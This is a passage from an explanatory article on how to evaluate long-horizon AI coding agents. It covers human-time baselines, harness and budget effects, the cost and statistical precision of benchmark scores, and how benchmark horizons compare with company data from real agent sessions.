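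METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being worth using. Newsroom America could equally have introduced the discrepancy when summarising METR's findings. "Borderline" is METR's own word, so it is the safer description. In another task, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

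Newsroom America adds that OpenAI has found a similar gap between METR's original tasks and work that its own employees assign. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. METR could easily record how long a researcher takes to design an evaluation, but a time horizon also needs a pass mark, and two researchers may disagree about whether a design is good enough. Long coding sessions involve similar decisions, such as whether to replace a failing design, even when automatic tests check the final program.

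### Substitutes for timing people

The cheapest substitute for timing people is to ask an expert how long the work would take, as most makers of long benchmarks do. Epoch AI estimates that rebuilding gotree would take 2 to 17 weeks. The top of that range is 8.5 times the bottom, or about three doublings, which is 11 months of progress at the rate reported in November. An estimate this wide can show that a task is very long, but it can't distinguish this year's models from last year's.

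A benchmark's makers could check their estimators' accuracy by including some tasks that people have already been timed on, without telling the estimators which ones. They could then correct for any consistent error. The correction would be less reliable where it is most needed, on projects much longer than any that people have been timed on.

Human times can also come from records of past work, such as the maintainers' times in METR's 2025 study of open-source issues. These records cost little and come from real work. But the workers usually took breaks and did other jobs in between, and they already knew the code, unlike the agent. Kwa and colleagues' pull requests show how large a difference that knowledge can make. Few projects record hours reliably.

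RE-Bench avoids the problem of unfinished attempts by having people work on each problem for a fixed time, about eight hours. Their average score becomes the standard for agents. Every attempt gives a usable result, even if the person would have needed another week to finish, and the cost is known in advance. This works only for tasks scored on a scale, such as making a program faster, and it shows whether an agent beats eight hours of human work but not by how much. For projects that take weeks, a benchmark could compare agents with what people achieve in the first 40 hours, though an agent might match a good first week and still be unable to finish.

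Researchers could also divide a long project into parts, time people on each, and add up the results. Different people could work on the parts at once, so nobody would have to stay for months. But each would need time to learn someone else's code, which would make the total too high. The total would also leave out the time people lose on a real project when an early decision turns out badly. Peng and colleagues face the same problem when they predict agents' results on long tasks from results on separate stages.

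Researchers can also estimate difficulty from agents' results alone, without human times. If agents that solve nearly everything on one benchmark solve only a tenth of another, the second must be harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle to put many benchmarks on a single scale. This scale is useful when benchmarks saturate quickly, because researchers can compare an agent that solves nearly all of one benchmark with older agents through another.

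Nguyen and Fithian point out that the resulting index is less interpretable than a time horizon. A manager can picture a task that takes a person a week, but a score of 150 has no meaning without other scores to compare it with. The method also can determine only that a task no agent has solved is harder than the solved ones, not how much harder. More than half of the tasks in Multi-step SWE are unsolved. Human times could distinguish a task that is slightly too hard for current agents from one that may take years of progress.

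METR has sometimes assessed models without using a single scale. In September 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on five difficult tasks, mainly to judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested the model's reasoning on a set of rated arguments. With so few tasks, METR's staff can look closely at each result and compare it with what good researchers achieve.

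Five tasks are too few to estimate a time horizon or rank two models of similar ability. Other laboratories would also find it hard to repeat a judgement that depends on METR's staff. The approach is better suited to a decision about a single model, such as whether it could automate a particular kind of research, than to a leaderboard comparing dozens of agents on the same terms.

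## Harness, budget, cost and statistical precision

A language model can't edit a file without a harness, and no agent can be left to work forever, so every benchmark score depends on the model, the harness and the budget together. A tester comparing agents has to decide which of these to hold fixed. Leaderboards often list only the model's name, but a five-point lead may come from a better model, a harness that suited it, a larger budget or luck.

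### The same model in different harnesses

Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in six harnesses on LoopsBench, the benchmark of 112 long projects. Each model worked once in a single stretch and once with an outer program that kept sending it back to unfinished work. The token counts are for the runs with the outer program.

| Harness | Solved in one stretch | Solved when sent back | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
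| Codex | 13.4% | 18.8% | 7.9 million |
| Claude Code | 12.5% | 17.9% | 7.0 million |
| GitHub Copilot | 10.7% | 15.2% | 8.3 million |
| OpenHands | 6.3% | 9.8% | 6.8 million |
| SWE-agent | 5.4% | 8.9% | 7.2 million |
| mini-swe-agent | 4.5% | 7.1% | 8.9 million |

When sent back, the same model solved 21 tasks in Codex and 8 in mini-swe-agent, which used the most tokens. That gap of nearly 12 points is larger than the 8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.2 in Codex. The order of the top two harnesses means little, since they differ by one task and each figure comes from a single run per task.

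Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much smaller harness effects on SWE-bench Verified. To test whether changing the harness alters a score more than rerunning the same one does, they ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically altered the result on 13% of tasks, and so did a rerun. On 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, averaged over four models.

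There were exceptions in both directions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the easier tasks. Its replies sometimes hit the maximum length, and OpenCode did not let it continue. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. A harness that does well with one model may therefore do badly with another. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across many benchmarks, the range among models was 5.2 times the range among harnesses.

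The harness probably matters more in long sessions, because it has to determine what to keep when the context window fills up. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested this by changing only part of one harness. The new version shortened old tool results as the window filled and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Current models have far larger windows, which a bug fix may never fill, but a session of several days will.

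Some of the gap on LoopsBench could also come from how well each harness was connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

### One shared harness or each developer's own

A tester can run every model in the same harness, which removes one difference between them, or run each in its developer's own product, which is closer to what customers buy. A shared harness may still favor some models. Liu and Han cite another study in which models trained further on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

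For Multi-step SWE, Zeng and colleagues ran the Claude models and three Chinese models in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex, Grok in Grok Build and Gemini 4 Argon in mini-swe-agent. The version of mini-swe-agent that Liu and Han tested cannot compact the conversation, so a run stops when the history no longer fits in the context window. Gemini's solve rate of 10.1% may therefore understate what the model could do in another harness, but nobody has run the comparison. Effort settings also differed, with seven of the nine models run at "max", Grok at "xhigh" and Gemini at "high".

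Desai and colleagues tested several models on SWE-Marathon in both a commercial product and an open harness, Terminus 2. Claude Opus 4.7 used a median of 21.9 million tokens per run in Claude Code and 4.4 million in Terminus 2. Even so, Claude Code had less repetition. Across all models, 4% of its tool calls repeated an earlier call in the same run, compared with 32% in Terminus 2. Testing even a few models in both kinds of harness gives readers some idea of how much a ranking depends on the harness. Testers also have to record the harness version, because popular harnesses have more than two releases a day.

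### Limits on time, tokens and money

A limit on clock time is easy to enforce and guarantees that the test ends. However, it favours models that produce text quickly and harnesses that run several agents at once, and a busy server can lower a score. A token limit removes the effect of server speed but favours models that write little and harnesses that send short prompts. A spending limit is closest to what a buyer cares about and favours cheap models, but the results go out of date when a provider changes its prices.

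These limits can favour different models, as the Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench records show. Li and colleagues estimated costs from public prices in June 2026. The last column is the cost of all 46 attempts divided by the number of tasks solved.

| Model | Tokens per task | Minutes per task | Cost per task | Solve rate | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 8.9 million | 75 | $10.95 | 28.3% | $39 |
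| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.3 million | 71 | $21.14 | 15.2% | $139 |
| MiniMax M3 | 20.2 million | 90 | $6.13 | 6.5% | $94 |
| Hy3 | 25.3 million | 176 | $3.62 | 2.2% | $167 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.9 million | 79 | $25.77 | 2.2% | $1,185 |

A limit of 5 million tokens would let the average GPT-5.6 Sol run finish but would stop the average MiniMax M3 run a quarter of the way through. A limit of $10 would stop the average GPT-5.6 Sol run about halfway through but would let the average MiniMax M3 run finish.

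Some testers limit the number of turns instead, but a turn can cover different amounts of work in different harnesses. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) limited two harnesses to 40 turns. Their system had no turn limit setting for the third, OpenCode, so only a 15-minute time limit applied, and some of its runs went past 60 turns.

It also matters whether the agent knows its time limit. In Multi-step SWE, a timer in the workspace shows the remaining time. In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues did not tell agents their limits, which range from 2 to 10 hours. An agent that doesn't know its limit can't sensibly decide when to stop adding features and start testing.

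### When agents run out of time

In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, most failures were time-outs. Li and colleagues report that 518 of 660 unsolved runs (79%) were still going when time ran out. Their other figures imply 732 unsolved runs, since 50 of the 782 runs succeeded. Even if none of the 72 runs missing from the first count timed out, the share would be 71%.

The runs that timed out rarely came close to succeeding. Their average score was between 0.10 and 0.35 out of 1, depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that their ranking partly measures how much an agent can get done in a fixed time. A company that can leave an agent running overnight might get a different ranking.

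In Multi-step SWE, only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the time allowed. When the same model passed a step in one run and failed it in another, the two sessions usually took about the same time.

The time limits probably explain much of the contrast. Most models in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench had 90 minutes for a whole task, while agents in Multi-step SWE had at least two hours for each step. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench also set its difficulty by running DeepSeek V4 Pro for 90 minutes at a time and adjusting the tasks until they were hard but still solvable. The models and harnesses differed too.

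Doubling the time could therefore change many scores on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, but would probably make little difference for most models on Multi-step SWE. Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro are the most likely to gain, because they ran out of time in 39% and 24% of their failed steps. Zeng and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their runs whether more time would help, because the agents seldom used all the time they had.

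### What a full test costs

Multi-step SWE allows 2 hours for 471 of its steps, 3 hours for 56 and 4 hours for 47. One pass through the benchmark can therefore take up to

471 × 2 + 56 × 3 + 47 × 4 = 1,298 agent hours.

The published results use four passes, which can take up to 5,192 hours, or 216 days on one machine. Other long benchmarks take less time, but still far more than a test of short bug fixes.

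| Benchmark | Runs per agent | Maximum agent hours |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, at 90 minutes per task | 46 | 69 |
| SWE-Marathon, at 2 to 10 hours per task | 100 | Under 1,000 |
| FrontierSWE, second version | 170 | 3,400 |
| Multi-step SWE | 276 | 5,192 |

Actual times are shorter. Agents in Multi-step SWE spent a median of 45 minutes on each step after the first. A tester with enough machines can run all the tasks at once, although the steps within a task must run in order. The longest task allows 60 hours, so 276 machines could finish everything in two and a half days, plus scoring time.

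Cost is harder to reduce. Zeng and colleagues do not report theirs, but Desai and colleagues write that a single run on SWE-Marathon can cost hundreds of dollars and a full set of runs tens of thousands. They list input prices of $5 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.435 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Input makes up about 99.5% of the benchmark's tokens, so the input price largely determines the total cost. At the all-model average of 27.2 million tokens per run, 100 runs would cost about $13,600 at the Claude price and $1,200 at the DeepSeek price.

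These are full prices, but providers often charge less for prompt text they have already processed. If nine tenths of the input is repeated text and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for it, the input bill falls by 81%. The costs for Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench also leave out such discounts, so real bills may be much lower and the order of the models may be different.

Shorter benchmarks are also expensive to run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public project that runs agents on several benchmarks and publishes the cost of each run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total cost of about $46,000 for 242 agent runs, and a median of roughly $800 to test one agent on eight benchmarks. At these prices, outside researchers can afford to check a few results on SWE-Marathon or Multi-step SWE, but most can't afford to repeat a whole leaderboard.

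### Success per dollar

Cost per attempt can be misleading, because the buyer also pays for the failures. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Hy3 was the cheapest model per attempt at $3.62, but it solved only one task, which brought its cost per success to $167. Grok 4.5 cost three times as much per attempt but less than a quarter as much per success.

This measure is unstable with so few successes. One more solved task would have halved Hy3's figure to $83. The measure also favours agents that solve a few easy tasks and quickly give up on the rest, and such agents are no use to someone with a hard project. It also leaves out the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

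Token counts need checking too. Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and divided the total tokens, including those from failed runs, by the number of tasks solved. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points, but the OpenCode harness appeared to use about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Goose's figure with Qwen 3.6 Plus was 28,142 tokens, which works out at about 13,500 per attempt, or roughly 750 for each of 18 turns. That is implausibly low, because a harness normally resends the whole conversation on every turn, so Goose may be reporting only part of what it sends. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust, though they list differences in token accounting among its likely causes. Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's token counts and one price list per model. They found that the most expensive harness cost between 10% more and 4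 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model.

A graph can show score and cost together without combining them into one number. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) plots each pairing of model and harness this way and draws a line, called the Pareto frontier, through those with the best accuracy for their cost. A pairing below the line is a poor choice because another is more accurate and costs the same or less. The plots use each pairing's best run, which favours pairings that had more runs.

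Many points on such a frontier could move if the tester repeated the runs. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan (2026) reanalysed HAL's data on seven benchmarks and found that 27 of the 35 steps from one agent on a frontier to the next were too small to distinguish from chance. The reported costs also differed by a factor of up to 11.7 from estimates based on token counts and standard prices.

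For long sessions, it would also help to plot each agent's score against spending, because one agent might do better on $20 and another on $200, and a single limit shows only one of these results. A tester could get a rough curve from one expensive run by saving the code at several points and scoring each copy, much as the LoopsBench verifier does at intervals. The early points would underestimate what an agent could do on a smaller budget if it had planned to use the whole one.

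### How precise a score is

Suppose an agent solves 30% of 20 tasks, with one run on each. The standard error, the usual measure of how far a result is likely to be from the true value, is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10,

or about 10 percentage points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, so the agent's true rate on tasks of this kind could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

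The uncertainty comes partly from the choice of tasks, since another 20 might have been easier, and partly from luck, since an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. With n tasks and K runs on each, the variance of the average score is

Var = (B + W/K) / n,

and the standard error is its square root. B is the between-task variance, which measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from task to task. W is the within-task variance, the average over the tasks of x(1 − x), where x is the agent's chance of passing a task. Repeating the runs reduces only the part that contains W. Adding tasks reduces both.

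At a solve rate of 30%, B and W add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If they are equal, each is 0.105.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 10.2 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 7.9 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 points |

Running 100 different tasks once each gives a much better estimate than running 20 tasks five times each, although both take 100 runs. Even an unlimited number of runs on 20 tasks would leave a standard error of 7.2 points.

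Desai and colleagues calculate their error bars as if each of an agent's 100 runs were on a separate task. For the best agent, at 26%, this gives a standard error of 4.4 points. If the between-task variance B and the within-task variance W were equal here too, the standard error would be about 7.6 points for long projects in general and 3.1 points for those 20 tasks. Both are legitimate, but a reader needs to know which one a chart shows, and most people want to know about projects that aren't in the benchmark.

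Related tasks reduce the precision further. Nine of the 112 LoopsBench tasks come from one charting library, ECharts, and an agent that handles its code well may do well on all nine. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error more than three times as large on some popular tests of language models. For the same reason, the 574 steps in Multi-step SWE give less precision than 574 separate tasks would.

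Repeated runs are still useful for comparing agents on a fixed set of tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they used. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their calculation that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per task and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. On Multi-step SWE, 36 passes could take up to 46,728 agent hours for each agent.

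### Which rankings the evidence supports

Zeng and colleagues publish a 95% range for each solve rate on Multi-step SWE.

| Model | Solve rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 11.6 to 25.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 9.8 to 26.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 5.8 to 15.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 5.1 to 15.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 2.9 to 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% | 2.9 to 10.9% |

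The top two are 0.7 points apart and each range is more than 14 points wide, so their order is not settled. Claude Opus 5.5 is very probably better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose entire range is below Opus's.

Two models whose ranges overlap may still differ in ability. All the models attempted the same tasks, so a set of unusually hard tasks would lower all their scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes how to account for this by comparing two models task by task. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Gemini 4 Argon by 8.4 points. If their results on the tasks were unrelated, the standard error of that lead would be about 4.3 points, and chance could just about explain the lead. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain it. Zeng and colleagues don't publish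 the paired comparison, but they could calculate it from their existing runs.

The published ranges also suggest that adding tasks would improve precision more than adding runs. For Claude Opus 5.5, the range implies a standard error of about 3.6 points with four runs per task. By the variance formula, unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 3.2. For Claude Fable 5.1, which tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task, the standard error would fall from 4.2 points to 4.0. Doubling the number of tasks, still with four runs each, would reduce the two models' standard errors to about 2.5 and 2.9 points.

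The number of tasks a benchmark needs depends on the smallest difference it should detect. To detect a difference 80% of the time, a tester needs a standard error of about 1/2.8 of that difference. If two agents' task results are as variable as those of Claude Opus 5.5 and have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 10-point difference with four runs per task would take about 70 tasks, close to the number in Multi-step SWE. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 280 tasks and up to 21,000 hours per agent at the same limits. Liu and Han calculate that their 445 shorter tasks can detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time, while their 45 hard ones detect a 12-point difference only about half the time.

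Someone who only wants to choose an agent can spend much less. Srinivasan tested a method called successive halving, which runs all the candidates on a few tasks, drops the weaker half, and uses the savings to run the rest on more tasks. On SWE-bench, it met Srinivasan's standard for a good choice at 6.6% of the cost of running every agent on every task. The calculation assumed that the tester knew each task's cost in advance, but costs are harder to predict for long sessions. Agents dropped early also get very imprecise scores, so the method suits a buyer better than a public leaderboard.

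## What real sessions show

A precise benchmark ranking may not show how agents will do in ordinary work. Companies whose staff use agents all day have more direct evidence, because their logs record what people asked for, what the agent did and whether anyone had to step in. OpenAI released estimates based on its own logs in September and November 2026.

### How OpenAI estimated success

A real session has no verifier, so someone has to work out afterwards whether it succeeded. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks its researchers had given to coding agents. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would have taken and left out any with an uncertain outcome. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

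Because it leaves out uncertain outcomes, OpenAI's sample may favour work that is easy to check, as benchmarks do. If an agent repairs a broken training job, the log will show whether the job runs, but if it recommends one experiment over another, nobody may ever find out whether the advice was good.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's November report, which has the same main title, gives success rates without intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of delegated tasks of two to four human hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI had updated its method, so these figures aren't directly comparable with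 the September ones.

Success varied even more by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Task length may explain some of this gap if monitoring tasks tend to be short. The other 75% of inference and serving tasks include some that agents completed after a person stepped in, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) overstates the failure rate by reporting it as 75%.

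Use of the agents grew faster than their success rates. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of tokens a day at public prices, and by October the median was $2,400. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Neither spending nor running time measures how much useful work the agents did. An agent stuck in a loop also uses tokens, and EconoTimes notes that spending may have risen partly because researchers moved to more expensive models.

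A change in how OpenAI's researchers get help is more convincing. They used to ask other teams when an experiment broke, but OpenAI reports that posts in one of the main channels for such requests have declined. Attendance also fell at the office hours several teams held for the same purpose, and one team stopped holding them. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Researchers would probably have kept asking their colleagues if the agents' answers had not worked.

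The Rundown AI reports that, in interviews, the same staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", a common term for careless machine-made work. Yet when a survey asked 101 people a hypothetical question about keeping frontier agents for three months, the median respondent was willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount to do so. The two findings are compatible because an agent can save a great deal of time and still produce code that somebody has to clean up.

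Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, where leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. This figure is a share of all the work, weighted by human time and based partly on Claude's own ratings, whereas OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks that people chose to delegate. A company could have a high success rate on a few delegated tasks while its agents led very little of its work.

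### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

People often cite METR's time-horizon chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that real work contradicts this use of the chart. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, estimated horizons from OpenAI's logs and from figures in Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, then compared them with benchmark horizons for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as his estimates from OpenAI's logs and 41 times as long as those from Google's figures.

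Naam also compared the company data with the strongest models available on September 1. Those models' 80% horizon came out at 26.7 hours, 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives real horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam attributes the gap to how benchmarks score tasks. Automatic scoring requires clear-cut tasks, which leave out much of the mess of real work. Model training may widen the gap. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use where nobody can define success or confirm it quickly. Models therefore get the most practice on the kind of task benchmarks contain.

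A rough version of Naam's calculation needs only OpenAI's two bands. It treats 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the bands, as typical task lengths and draws a curve of the shape METR uses through the two success rates. The last column repeats the October calculation, assuming that a fifth of the delegated tasks were impossible.

| | March | October | October, if 20% of tasks were impossible |
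|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 44 minutes |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The trend in the table depends heavily on whether the 50% or 80% measure is used. Agents improved 2.6-fold in seven months by the 50% measure, a doubling of the horizon about every five months, but hardly improved by the 80% measure. The second result fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly than forecast.

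But the 80% figures are fragile, because they come from extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the lower band. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only a few minutes. Success rates for tasks of 10 or 20 minutes would give a much firmer estimate.

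### How much of the gap is real

Naam's article responds to three objections: the benchmark index behind the comparison may be a poor measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some real tasks may be impossible.

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam converted models' scores on it into METR horizons, so the 26.7 hours is an estimate of what METR would have found. METR's own range for a leading model can span a factor of ten, and the conversion adds more uncertainty. This uncertainty could change the ratio of 33 considerably, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

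If Anthropic's models were the strongest on September 1, comparing them with sessions at OpenAI and Google would exaggerate the gap between benchmarks and real work. This would mostly affect the larger ratios, because the ratios of 33 and 41 compare the same models.

A stronger objection is that some tasks are impossible. A user may ask an agent to halve the memory use of a program that already uses as little as it can, or to fix a fault that lies in another company's service. If a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 80% of the total, however short the tasks were. Allowing for such tasks nearly triples the 80% horizon in the table. This would cut a ratio of 33 to about 12, which is still a large gap.

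Classifier errors would have a similar effect. Suppose the classifier mislabels one in ten successes and one in ten failures. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would still appear to have 50%, because the errors cancel out. But an agent would need a true rate of 87.5% to appear to have 80%, and it would reach that rate only on shorter tasks. The errors would therefore make agents look less reliable on easy tasks than they are.

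People tend to give agents work they expect them to do well, which can raise the success rate. As they come to trust the agents, they hand over harder tasks, which can lower it. Suppose that in spring an agent completes 60% of routine tasks and 10% of novel ones, and its user delegates 90 routine tasks and 10 novel ones. The overall rate is 55%. By autumn the agent completes 70% of routine tasks and 30% of novel ones, but the user now delegates 50 of each, so the overall rate falls to 50% even though the agent has improved at both kinds of work. EconoTimes and The Rundown AI both report OpenAI's warning that changes in what people delegate may have affected its figures.

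The two measures also count success differently. METR gives the agent full instructions and scores what it produces without help. In OpenAI's unassisted rate, a task does not count as a success if a person intervened, even if the agent would have finished it alone. But the classifier may accept work that would have failed a strict test.

The largest adjustment may come from how well the human in each estimate knows the code. METR times people who are new to it, and Kwa and colleagues found that such people took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a small set of real issues. OpenAI's bands use "the estimated time a human would take". If that human is an OpenAI researcher who already knows the system, the 50% horizon of 2.2 hours would be 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer. The upper end is about a working week, roughly the horizon that press accounts of METR's November update give for GPT-6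 Astra.

That calculation relies on a ratio from a handful of issues, and delegated research tasks may require less knowledge of the codebase. Still, it means that a benchmark horizon of a week and a real one of two hours could both be accurate. Naam's data is good evidence that METR's chart doesn't show how long a job a company can delegate without supervision. Much of the 33-fold gap may come from differences in definition, so the data doesn't show that agents are 33 times less capable than the chart implies.

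Epoch AI made a related argument in *Where's my ten minute AGI*, when the best models had 50% horizons of about an hour. It calculated that demanding much higher reliability could shrink such a horizon more than tenfold. It also noted that METR's tasks seldom require outside context, while most real work does, even in software.

### The user's part in a session

OpenAI wrote in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents completed only 35% of tasks of four to eight hours without help. Both can be true because the intern works "under human direction". Much of the result of a long session depends on the kind of direction given.

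Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a shop's search page faster. The agent reuses recent search results, so the page shows items that have sold out, and the developer explains that stock levels must be current. The agent's next version breaks the page on phones, and the developer points this out. Once the page is fast, the developer decides that it should also update as the customer types. A log would show three interventions, but only the second was plainly the agent's mistake. The first came from an unclear request and the third from a change of mind.

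A count of interventions treats all three alike and can make good conduct look like a weakness. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Most companies would want an agent to ask before changing a live system. But a classifier that recorded the engineer's answer as help would rate this session below one in which the agent deployed the repair without asking.

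In *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of help improve agents' results. The benchmark's 20 command-line tasks, drawn from a pool of 958 university assignments and 50 real workflows, would each take an expert more than 16 hours on average. They tested two agents with no help and with four kinds of help, including self-correction, in which the agent tried again after seeing its previous test results; a plan, in which a person outlined the approach at the start without giving any code; and live guidance, in which the agent could ask a person for advice up to three times.

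| Help given | GPT-5.3 Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Self-correction with test results | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Plan at the start | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Live guidance | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Plan and live guidance | 50.0% | 61.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, the gains from self-correction were marginal and those from human help were significantly higher. The table doesn't support this, since self-correction added 25 points for one agent and 38 for the other, and replacing it with the best form of human help added only another 10 and 7. Each of the 20 tasks is worth 5 points, so these last two differences are weak evidence that human help works better.

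GPT-5.3 Codex took 11 minutes per task with a plan, compared with 27 minutes when it corrected itself, and solved about as many tasks. This fits what Feng and colleagues often found in the 50 failed runs they read, where an agent made a superficial change, ran the same command, got the same error and started again. A person who says at the start which approach will work can prevent some of these loops.

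Both kinds of help were better than most users could offer. Self-correction depended on results from the benchmark's tests, and a user without a thorough test suite has no comparable results to share. The team also prepared a working solution to every task, so the people giving advice could know what would work. However, people had less influence than they normally do because they could respond only when the agent asked, while a developer who sees an agent going wrong can interrupt it.

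Repeated correction also risked breaking features that already worked. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the old features working on 95% of tasks in its second round and 90% in its third. The drop was only one task, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a similar one, from 85% to 80%. GPT-5.3 Codex improved to 100%. An agent may break working features when it makes a larger change to fix the last few failures, so more feedback won't always lead to better code.

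### What a simulated user can replace

Hiring developers for hundreds of long sessions would be very expensive, and each developer would treat the agents differently. SWE-INTERACT uses a simulated user instead. A language model can fill this role if the designer gives it the full task and instructs it to reveal the details a few at a time. It can also give every agent the same opening request.

A simulated user is a reasonable way to test whether an agent asks for missing information. If the simulated user begins with "add a way to export the accounts", the agent should find out which file format is needed before building anything. The simulated user can also repeat an earlier rule, point out a failure, or change its mind in a way the designer planned, such as by requesting a second currency halfway through. The verifier can then check that the final program follows the latest instruction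 without losing the earlier ones.

The planned change is the same whatever the agent has built, but people often change their minds because of what they see. Someone who tries a draft of an accounts program may realise that the monthly report is useless and ask for something different. A simulated user that is given the finished specification has its requirements fixed from the start. It may also describe a fault too precisely, because it can compare the program with the specification, while a real customer might only write that the totals look odd.

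Simulated users are also more patient than real ones. They will answer a tenth trivial question as readily as the first, so a benchmark that doesn't penalise questions favours agents that ask too many. The designer can limit the number of questions or deduct points for each one, but needs to know how much an interruption disrupts a real developer's work to set a sensible penalty.

Designers could check a simulated user by having developers work through a small share of the same tasks. If the agents rank in roughly the same order with both, the simulated user is good enough for ranking them. The success rates could still be unrealistic, since a simulated user who is more cooperative than real developers could raise every agent's score by the same amount.

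### Whether more code means more finished software

Companies can also count what their staff produce. OpenAI reports that its researchers are contributing code faster, and that in August they ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The company's computing capacity also grew, so agents may not account for all of the increase, and OpenAI warns that such figures are hard to interpret.

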